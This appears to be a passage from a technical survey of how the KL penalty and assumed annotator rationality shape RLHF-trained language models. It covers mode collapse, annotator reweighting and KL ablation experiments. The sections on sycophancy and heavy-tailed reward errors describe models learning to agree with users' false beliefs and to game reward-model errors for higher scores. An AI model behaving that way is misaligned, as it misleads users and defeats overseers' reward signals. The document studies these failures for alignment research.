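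When two answers differ in both score and starting probability, λ determines which one the trained model gives more often. The two are equally likely when λ equals the gap in scores divided by the gap in log-probabilities. If 60% of people prefer A but the reference model gives it only 20% of the time, that value is 0.405/ln 4, or about 0.29. The trained model usually gives A, the majority's preference, when λ is below 0.29, and B, the reference model's more likely answer, when λ is above it. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at λ = 0.132 and observed it between 0.15 and 0.10.

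Some researchers swap the two models in the KL divergence, hoping to make the trained model cover every plausible answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the swapped penalty can also have a concentrated optimum. In the running example, though, its optimum is less concentrated than the usual penalty's. With an even reference model, A gets 89.2% at λ = 0.1, instead of 98.3%. At λ = 0.01, B gets 1.2%, compared with practically nothing under the usual penalty.

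Their remedy changes the scores. The developer picks a threshold for a good answer, and an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Every good answer y then receives the score

r(z) + λ · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

In the formula for the optimum, the added term cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally likely. This moves the value judgment from the choice of λ to the choice of threshold. If A and B both pass, the model gives each of them half the time, whether people split 60–40 or 95–5 between them. Equal probabilities are more suitable for two valid proofs of a theorem than for two political opinions.

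GX-Chen and colleagues first tried the remedy on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer received a score of 1. Across a range of λ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already output more often. With the adjusted scores, many runs produced a model that gave both numbers about equally often.

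The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. In a chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 under a standard method to 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with the swapped one, with standard errors of about 0.25. A separate measure of differences in meaning did not improve, but answers scored higher on a reward model not used in training. On one drug-design task, the adjusted scores raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834.

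### Possible but unlikely answers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents collapse. If λ is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal model. This follows from the closed-form optimum, since exp(r/λ) is never zero.

Both results are correct, because one is about which answers are possible and the other is about which are likely. In the 60–40 example with an even reference model and λ = 0.01, the odds against B are about 4 × 10^17 to one. A service that answered the question a billion times a day would give B about once in a million years, so people who prefer B would gain nothing from the guarantee that it remains possible.

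### Drift during training

Some of the runs in the random-number experiment settled on 2. The optimum can't explain this, because 1 and 2 earned the same score and the starting model favoured 1. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how models change during training. They study an idealized learner that chooses among whole outcomes and improves its average reward in very small steps. If outcome i has probability p_i, and its reward exceeds the current average by a_i, then

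rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 30%, and a wrong answer 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets an update of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, because the model gives it less often. The gap between them widens even though neither is better. In real training, chance differences in early samples could determine which answer becomes more common.

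Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting growth as exponential. This overstates the growth for equally good answers, because the advantages shrink as the model stops making mistakes, so the gap keeps widening but more and more slowly. A KL penalty can limit the drift, but they note that developers have to tune it carefully.

Their alternative divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of outcomes that are already likely. The learner then has a stable point at which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. A standard method put most of its probability in one region, while theirs covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

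Setting each response's probability in proportion to its reward makes sense only if the rewards have a meaningful zero point, which rewards learned from human comparisons lack. If A scores 0.405 and B scores 0, the model would always give A. Adding 1 to both scores fits the comparisons equally well, but the model would then give A 58% of the time. Using exp(r) as the reward avoids this problem, and the model gives A 60% of the time, as in preference matching.

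The method also estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a batch of samples. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a developer would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

### Right-or-wrong scores

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines training in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. As λ approaches 0, the optimal model approaches the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. In theory, then, a very small λ preserves the existing variety among correct answers, whereas with graded scores it leaves only the top-scoring answer.

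But when λ is exactly 0, every model that is always right has the same average score, including one that always repeats a single correct answer, so the objective does not reward variety among them.

Dymetman also shows how little a value of λ means by itself. If the reference model is right a fraction c of the time and the developer wants the trained model to be right a fraction μ of the time, the required setting is

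λ = 1 / [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(c/(1 − c))].

For a target of 90%, this gives λ = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.46 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90% of the time, λ is infinite, meaning the model does not change. Dymetman suggests choosing μ instead of λ. People outside the laboratory could have an opinion about μ, though the developer would need to estimate c first.

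A real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. His model chooses each token based only on the one before, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. At λ = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At λ = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences with a different middle token would make up about 49% of the ideal distribution.

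Lowering λ made the model more accurate and less varied, although the same kind of model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution. Large language models can look back further than one token, so Dymetman presents their collapse as a qualitative prediction. But in his experiments with small λ, even a model that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed because of the path training took.

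### Agreement with the user

λ also affects sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove exactly when optimization increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. At the optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

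p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over all answers. (Their β is 1/λ.) Agreement increases if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. When λ is large, this reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score.

When λ is small, the highest scores matter much more than the average. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Correcting answers all score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3.

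| λ | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 1 | 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% |

A developer who tested only λ = 2 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify, because p(1 − p) is close to 0. A low rate of agreement protects only against moderate differences in score. If the reference model in the example agreed 1% of the time, the trained model would agree 5% of the time at λ = 0.5 and almost always at λ = 0.1.

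They trace the scores back to annotators' choices by looking at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds in their favour are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win the majority of votes in most pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if they win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11.

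To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because the model was told to agree or correct, this figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot would agree unprompted.

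They then increased optimization pressure by drawing N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction, though choosing the best of N differs from training under a KL penalty. It also suggests that no single λ is safest for every prompt, because stronger optimization makes the model more truthful where the reward model scores correction higher and less truthful where it scores agreement higher.

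Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop the increase in sycophancy. The penalty is λ · ln(m₁/m₀) whenever that is positive, which is 0.86 points in the example at λ = 0.5. They prove that this penalty produces the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among all models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. It also allows as much sycophancy as the reference model shows, so a developer who wants less has to choose a target.

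### Errors with heavy tails

On the insurance reading, a large enough λ limits the damage from a faulty reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely. They treat the reward model's score as an answer's true value plus an error, and their result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly.

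Suppose a model raises its average score by about 10 points by replacing a small share of its answers, 10/t, with answers that score t or more. The table gives the KL divergence this adds if such answers originally had probability 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| Score t | Share of answers moved | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
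| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can gain the 10 points with almost no divergence by giving answers that are ever rarer and more overrated. Even at λ = 100, the penalty for the second row is only 0.015 points. The remaining 99.999% of answers are no better than before, so the average score rises without benefiting users. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. They prove that such models exist for any λ, but not that training will find one.

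Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering λ towards 0 raises the optimal model's average true value without limit. A developer would then need little protection from the errors, whereas no λ would protect a developer whose errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty is more useful when errors are light-tailed but related to true value. Annotators' liking for agreement may well be an error of this kind, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice.

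To find out which case applies, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, but the result for Starling on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average score by only about 0.02 points while adding 13.35 units of divergence, a very small gain for so much divergence. These tests measured the scores and not the errors in them, but it would be unusual for the errors to be heavy-tailed when the scores are light-tailed.

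Later reward models may behave differently. Adjusting λ during training to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, does not remove the danger. Kwa and colleagues think that with heavy-tailed errors, this approach would probably leave true value close to where it started. A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the scores, but not by increasing λ.

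## Experiments on the assumed rationality of annotators

Researchers cannot infer η from votes alone, so to test a value of it they need true scores from another source. Most simulate the annotators and choose the scores themselves. Others assign real people a goal or use questions that have correct answers.

### Guessing too high and guessing too low

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people guiding a robot around small grids of coloured cells, where each cell's colour determined its points. The simulated people demonstrated a route, compared two routes, or pressed a stop button to end a route early. The robot had to work out which of 1,000 possible score functions the person had from five such pieces of feedback.

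The robot used an η of 1, the true η, or an estimate from a calibration stage with 20 pieces of feedback on known score functions. The researchers then measured how many points it lost by acting on what it had learned. When people chose very noisily, so that 1 was far too high, the robot did significantly better with the estimate than with η = 1, and about as well as with the true value. Using η = 1 did much less harm when it was too low.

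Suppose A is one point better than B, but a robot starts out thinking it equally likely that B is one point better than A. The robot then sees a person choose between them five times. If the person's real η is 0.4, there is a 32% chance that they choose B most of the time. In that case, a robot that assumes η = 5 is at least 99.3% sure of the wrong answer, while one that assumes 0.4 is usually only 60% sure of it. If the person's real η is 5, there is a 97% chance that they choose A all five times, which leaves a robot that assumes 0.4 only 88% sure of the right answer. The assumed η never changes which answer the robot favours here, but it matters when the robot has to weigh these choices against other evidence or decide whether to check before acting.

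The advice to guess low applies less clearly when the robot also decides what to ask. In one simulation, demonstrations had an η of 0.1 and comparisons an η of 10. A robot that assumed 1 for both learned less, and much of the shortfall came from requesting the wrong kind of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five score functions. Slippery controls made demonstrating hard. Estimating η improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers gave the participants their goals, so the study measured how well people carried out a known task.

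### A short-sighted chooser

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who err in the same direction every time rather than at random. One of them plans only four steps ahead, on a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. This person prefers the larger reward but walks to the small one, because the larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one, and becomes surer of this after watching more walks. Lowering η only makes the observer reach this wrong conclusion more slowly.

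Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting η helped with some simulated biases, including short-sightedness, but not with optimism about chance events. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

Chan and colleagues used random decision problems with 64 possible score functions to measure the harm done by an observer's wrong model of a person. A person's bias did far less damage when the observer knew about it than when the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with η = 10. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior beliefs about the score functions.

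A bias can help an observer who understands it to infer preferences. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and an observer who knew about the short horizon could narrow the four possibilities to about two. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often still did better than one who used the Boltzmann model.

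Chan and colleagues simulated all of their choosers, but *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) also tests predictions against real people. It describes a commuter who takes the longer route A four days running. If the commuter's goal is known, Boltzmann rationality still predicts the shorter route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. The paper's alternative model assumes that people choose a whole pattern of behaviour and stick to it. This model predicted how people played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality did. Annotators have habits too. If someone always favours the longer answer, a Bradley-Terry fit treats a hundred such choices as a hundred separate pieces of evidence that length is good.

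### A separate η for each comparison

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to catch such errors one comparison at a time. Their main example is the Linda problem, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

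A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability b that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own η (the paper's β):

η = σ(k · (θ − b)).

The threshold θ is the value of b at which η falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes η drop sharply, from 0.95 at b = 0.3 to 0.05 at b = 0.5.

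The judge rates the chosen answer, so an annotator who avoids the bias a question invites keeps nearly full weight. Rating the answer was essential, because when the researchers used only the question's risk of bias, the trained model did no better than with a constant η.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, with 21 questions held back for testing. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers removed stereotyping. The researchers created the preference labels without annotators. They paired a correct or least biased answer with a biased one, and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the other. They then trained a reward model on these labels and trained a language model, Mistral-7B, against the reward model, with λ set to 0.04 whether or not η varied.

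Before this training, Mistral-7B gave the sound answer on 42.4% of CogBias test questions. The table shows the results afterwards.

| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers with η = 1 | Sound answers with adjusted η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Constant η values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did a random η for each question. This is to be expected, because if every label on a question has the same positive η, the answer with more labels gets the higher score whatever its value. A harder test would have been to let the judge choose between the answers. On CogBias validation pairs, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the trained model.

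On BRU, the adjusted model gave the correct answer 49.2% of the time, compared with 9–10% for constant η. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 questions this difference was not statistically significant. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias.

Horter and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score fell by half a point, which was also not significant. One test of factual accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model writes or codes.

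The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with constant η. For the four types where it was less than 55% accurate, the share rose by at most one point. The comparison model was right only 1.8% of the time overall and had little room to get worse, so the finding that a poor judge did no harm is less reassuring than Horter and colleagues suggest.

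### How a lower η reduces a vote

For a single comparison, let g be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(ηg), and its derivative with respect to g is

−η · σ(−ηg).

Training therefore pushes the gap up with a force of η · σ(−ηg). When the scores start out equal, σ(−ηg) is one half, so the force is 0.475 for a comparison with η = 0.95 and 0.025 for one with η = 0.05.

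Now take one label for the sound answer, with b = 0.3, and three for the biased answer, each with b = 0.5. Let d be the sound answer's score minus the biased answer's. The two sides balance when

0.95 · σ(−0.95d) = 3 · 0.05 · σ(0.05d),

which, with unrounded values of η, happens at d ≈ 2.6. With η = 1 for every label, they would balance at d = −ln 3, or about −1.1. The judge has turned a three-to-one defeat into a clear win.

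The answer with the larger total η wins, so η acts as a voting weight. Each label's loss is convex in d, so the direction of the total force at d = 0 determines the sign of the final gap. That force is half the difference between the sums of η on the two sides.

The outcome is sensitive to both tuned numbers, θ and k. If θ rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the judge's estimates stay the same, the sound label has an η of almost 1 and the three biased labels have 0.5 each, so the biased labels win by 1.5 to 1. If θ stays at 0.4 and k falls from 30 to 5, the biased labels win by 1.13 to 0.62.

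### Overruling a stated preference

A language model and two tuned numbers now determine how much each person's stated preference counts. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where psychological experiments have long found that people choose less rationally.

This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the popular answer is wrong whatever anyone values. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, another of the biases in BRU. Suppose an annotator prefers advice to finish a degree that the student no longer enjoys. The annotator may be giving weight to years that the student cannot get back, or may believe that finishing what one starts is part of a good life. The judge has only the annotator's choice as evidence, and a high b would treat the annotator's values as a mistake in the second case.

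Giving less weight to probable errors is ordinary good practice when annotators provide evidence about a fact, but it takes away part of their vote when they represent the public.

The test sets also made the method easier to get right than it would be on contested questions. Horter and colleagues say they chose k and θ by how well the resulting model separated sound from biased choices on validation questions. On CogBias, they also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find where the judge was systematically backwards, and reversed its scores there. Neither step is possible for a question about the minimum wage, because there are no agreed right answers to check against. For BRU, the final threshold was the median bias score of the training answers. This threshold needs no correct answers, but it marks about half of all answers as suspect, however sound they are.

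### Unreliable annotators and dissenting ones

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability for each annotator instead of each comparison. It uses real human choices, including 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset. The method alternates between inferring the true preference for each comparison, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores, and rescoring annotators by how often they match the inferred preferences. The scores are rates of agreement between 0 and 1, so they serve the same purpose as η on a different scale. The average score was 0.646.

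The method gives unanimous comparisons more weight in training than divided ones, but at most about 1.8 times as much. It also discards comparisons it classes as ties, whose share rose from 12% under simple vote-counting to 29%. With direct preference optimization, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

This procedure cannot tell an unreliable annotator from a dissenting one. Someone whose consistent minority view differs from the consensus on 30% of comparisons gets roughly the same score as someone who shares the consensus but mislabels 30% of them by mistake. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer, but they still grade people against it. They also found that most of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled very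 few comparisons. *PEBS* deals with scarce data by pulling each rater's estimates towards the group's, but it estimates how people use a rating scale, not how reliable they are.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) goes further and allows a negative η (called α in the paper), which reverses an annotator's choices. The researchers tested this on simulated annotators. In one robot task with three reliable annotators and one who tended to prefer the worse option, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time with this method, and almost never with a standard method that trusted everyone equally.

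Once η can be negative, we cannot tell from the data which group of annotators is reliable. All scores start at zero and all annotators start with the same η, so the larger group determines the direction of the scores. In simulations with ten annotators, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. With one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200 runs.

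The method can distinguish carelessness from consistent opposition. A simulated annotator who reversed only some of their choices got an η near zero or slightly above it, not a negative one. But the method treats consistent opposition as error. If 60% of annotators always took one side of a political question and 40% the other, it would tend to treat the minority's choices as evidence for the majority's view. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's choices could override valid preferences. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a related idea to language models, and reverses labels that the model in training rates as probably wrong. It may fail if that model starts out badly misaligned, because the starting model affects whose labels are reversed.

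Separating dissent from error requires information beyond the annotators' votes, some of which can come from the task itself. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

Another source is knowledge of who the annotators are. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that estimates a separate correct label for each known group and judges annotators against their own group. Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority that sometimes disagreed with the rest. The method's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct label. They point out that the standard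 approach can lead researchers to mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

They also tried the method on ratings from real people. For politeness, models trained on the method's labels matched each group's ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on the raw labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Small groups need much more data. In simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of annotators, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. The method also assumes that everyone in a group shares one view, so when the groups are men and women, it still treats a woman who disagrees with most other women as making mistakes.

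## Training experiments that vary the KL penalty

Researchers can test λ more directly than η, because they can train the same model twice with different penalties and compare. The results conflict on whether the penalty helps, partly because researchers measured different things and partly because the same λ can be a strong penalty in one experiment and a weak one in another.

### Reward over-optimization

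Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before the true quality of its answers falls. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

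The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score's change from its starting value was close to

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is a − b − b · ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It is back at its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. Since the divergence is d squared, a model has lost everything it gained once its divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher.

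Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments at λ = 0. When they added penalties of various sizes, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have. At any given distance, the penalized models scored higher on the smaller reward model. Theory predicts this, because the optimum under a KL penalty has the highest average score of any model at its distance. But the gold score was no higher, so the extra points came from the smaller reward model's errors.

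Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far the model moves in each update, which is itself a kind of penalty. If the result holds more widely, developers can limit how far the model drifts through the number of training steps instead of λ, so a developer who sets λ to 0 and stops after 1,000 steps has still chosen a limit.

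The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out cases where annotators choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, such as one that flatters them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to direct preference optimization and similar methods. When GPT-4 judged quality, the same curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tighter penalty may therefore change both what a model learns from the comparisons and how much.

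### Rewards with a right answer

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly use tasks with a definite right answer, such as a proof that a program can check. If the purpose of the KL penalty is to protect against a faulty reward model, it is less needed for these tasks, and several research groups have dropped it.

All of these comparisons use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the algorithm standardises their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

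In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, on 20,000 questions, many of them visual mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks and on two categories of question from the first benchmark.

| | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 57.8% | 64.1% | 60.5% |
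| MathVerse | 35.0% | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| MathVista, statistical reasoning | 73.8% | 78.1% | 69.4% |
| MathVista, visual questions | 47.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The model without a penalty learned faster, but its MathVista accuracy began to fall later in training, while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model also did consistently better on general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues think the unpenalized model was forgetting what it had known. Even with the penalty, accuracy on statistical reasoning ended below its starting point.

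They then tried a penalty that varies with difficulty. For each correct answer, they multiplied λ by 1 − exp(e · (d − 1)), where d is the fraction of the model's attempts at that question that fail. A correct answer therefore carries 91% of the usual penalty if seven of eight attempts succeed, but only 29% if one does. This raised MathVista accuracy to 66.1%. Reducing λ linearly instead gave only 63.5%, slightly less than training without any penalty. The method also requires knowing which answers are correct, so it doesn't help with questions on which people legitimately disagree.

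In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) tested whether the KL penalty could stabilize training. They trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to write programs for graphics processors, and scored each program on correctness and speed. At λ = 0, long training runs ended in repetitive nonsense. The first sign came after 40 steps, when the model, which had always begun its reasoning with "Okay," produced openings such as "Okay Amigos".

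KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning without making the model more stable. At λ = 0.001, the average reward plateaued while the run without a penalty kept improving. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the algorithm adjusts for answer length worked better. Together they delayed the nonsense until about step 100.

### One attempt or many

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) compared KL penalties of λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.10 on theorem proving. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, on about 9,600 theorems. They measured how often at least one of N attempts at a new theorem succeeded, for N up to 512.

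At λ = 0.02, training greatly improved the success rate for up to about 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original. To see how both can happen, suppose a model proves one theorem half the time and another once in 128 attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to one in 1,000. The average success rate then rises from 25% to 45% with one attempt per theorem, but falls from 99% to 70% with 512.

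Raising λ to 0.10 prevented the decline at large N, but the model was still not much better there than the original. He and colleagues found that training made common proofs more likely but almost never did the same for the rarest ones, even though in theory a right-or-wrong reward should multiply the probability of every correct proof of a theorem by the same factor. A larger λ kept the rare proofs from disappearing but added no incentive to make them more likely.

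He et al. reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reductions for the proofs the model already found most likely. Combined with a larger KL penalty (λ = 0.10), this substantially improved success over many attempts but slightly reduced success on the first one or two. They therefore describe the larger penalty as a supporting change, not a solution.

The best λ here depends on how people use the model. Someone who can check hundreds of proofs automatically needs the rare ones, while someone who asks once does not. A developer who tunes λ on single-attempt accuracy is favouring users who ask once.

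### Collapse and no effect

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports the strongest evidence for a penalty. Very small models, trained from scratch, had to output a target sequence of tokens and earned a reward only if every token was right. An untrained model would get a seven-token sequence right about once in 128 attempts. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.04, the trained models got 14.5% of seven-token sequences wrong, compared with 66.6% at λ = 0. For ten tokens, the error was 50.4% with the penalty and over 95% without it. Without the penalty, the error grew during training.

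The groups where every attempt fails may be part of the explanation. Their scores are all equal, so they don't show which attempt was better, but the penalty can still pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. In a related experiment with eight-token sequences, Kaddour removed all groups with equal scores from training, and the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

This penalty measures divergence from a copy of the model made just before each round of training, whereas the usual one measures it from a fixed reference model. It therefore limits how far the model moves in each round but not its total movement over many rounds. A model that starts with random weights also has no earlier knowledge or opinions to preserve. The result is good evidence that a penalty can stabilise training, but it does not show that staying close to a reference model is worthwhile.

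Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, saw no noticeable effect from the KL penalty. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters to play Twenty Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. The success rate on the training words changed in much the same way during training with and without the penalty.

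Two features of the experiment may have made the penalty unnecessary. The models had already learned from demonstrations of the game, so they had less left to learn. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may limit drift. The comparison covers only success at the game, so it doesn't show whether the penalty preserved the models' other abilities.

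### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | λ | Effect of the larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Visual reasoning | off or on | Slower learning, better general abilities |
| Baronio and colleagues | Programs for graphics processors | 0, 0.001 or 0.01 | Slower learning, no more stability |
| He and colleagues | Formal proofs | 0.02 or 0.10 | No decline over many attempts |
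| Kaddour | Short token sequences | 0 or 0.04 | Much lower error |
| Auzina and colleagues | Twenty Questions | off or on | None noticeable |

The values of λ in this table aren't directly comparable, because divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. Suppose a model drifts by an average of 0.05 units per token. The proofs in He and colleagues' experiment could be up to 512 tokens long, and the answers in Baronio and colleagues' up to 16,384 when training began. At full length, the total divergence is about 26 units for a proof and 819 for a program. The penalty is then 0.51 points for the proof at λ = 0.02 and 0.82 points for the program at λ = 0.001. The λ that looks twenty times smaller imposes the larger penalty. (GRPO's original version divides both the score and the penalty by the answer's length, which doesn't change their relative size.)

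This could explain why such a small λ made learning stall. A model in training moves towards the optimum in small steps, and a penalty on thousands of tokens at once may well slow it down long before it gets there. The stall is hard to explain from the formula for the optimum alone, in which λ = 0.001 is a very weak penalty.

Standardising the scores also changes the strength of the penalty from question to question. Correct and incorrect attempts end up 2 points apart if half of a model's attempts succeed, but 5.7 points apart if only one of 32 does. The same λ is therefore almost three times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder question.

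The experiments also differ in how much there was to gain from staying close to the reference model. Hong and colleagues' model had general abilities that training could erode, and He and colleagues' model could already produce many rare proofs. Baronio and colleagues' starting model solved only 56% of the test tasks even with many attempts and corrections, so it was often a poor guide, and staying close to it was mostly a disadvantage.

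Hong and colleagues could have reported a clear win for either setting on MathVista, depending on when they stopped their two runs. Most of these experiments compare only two settings, so they can't show whether a value in between would have done better than both.

### Forgetting

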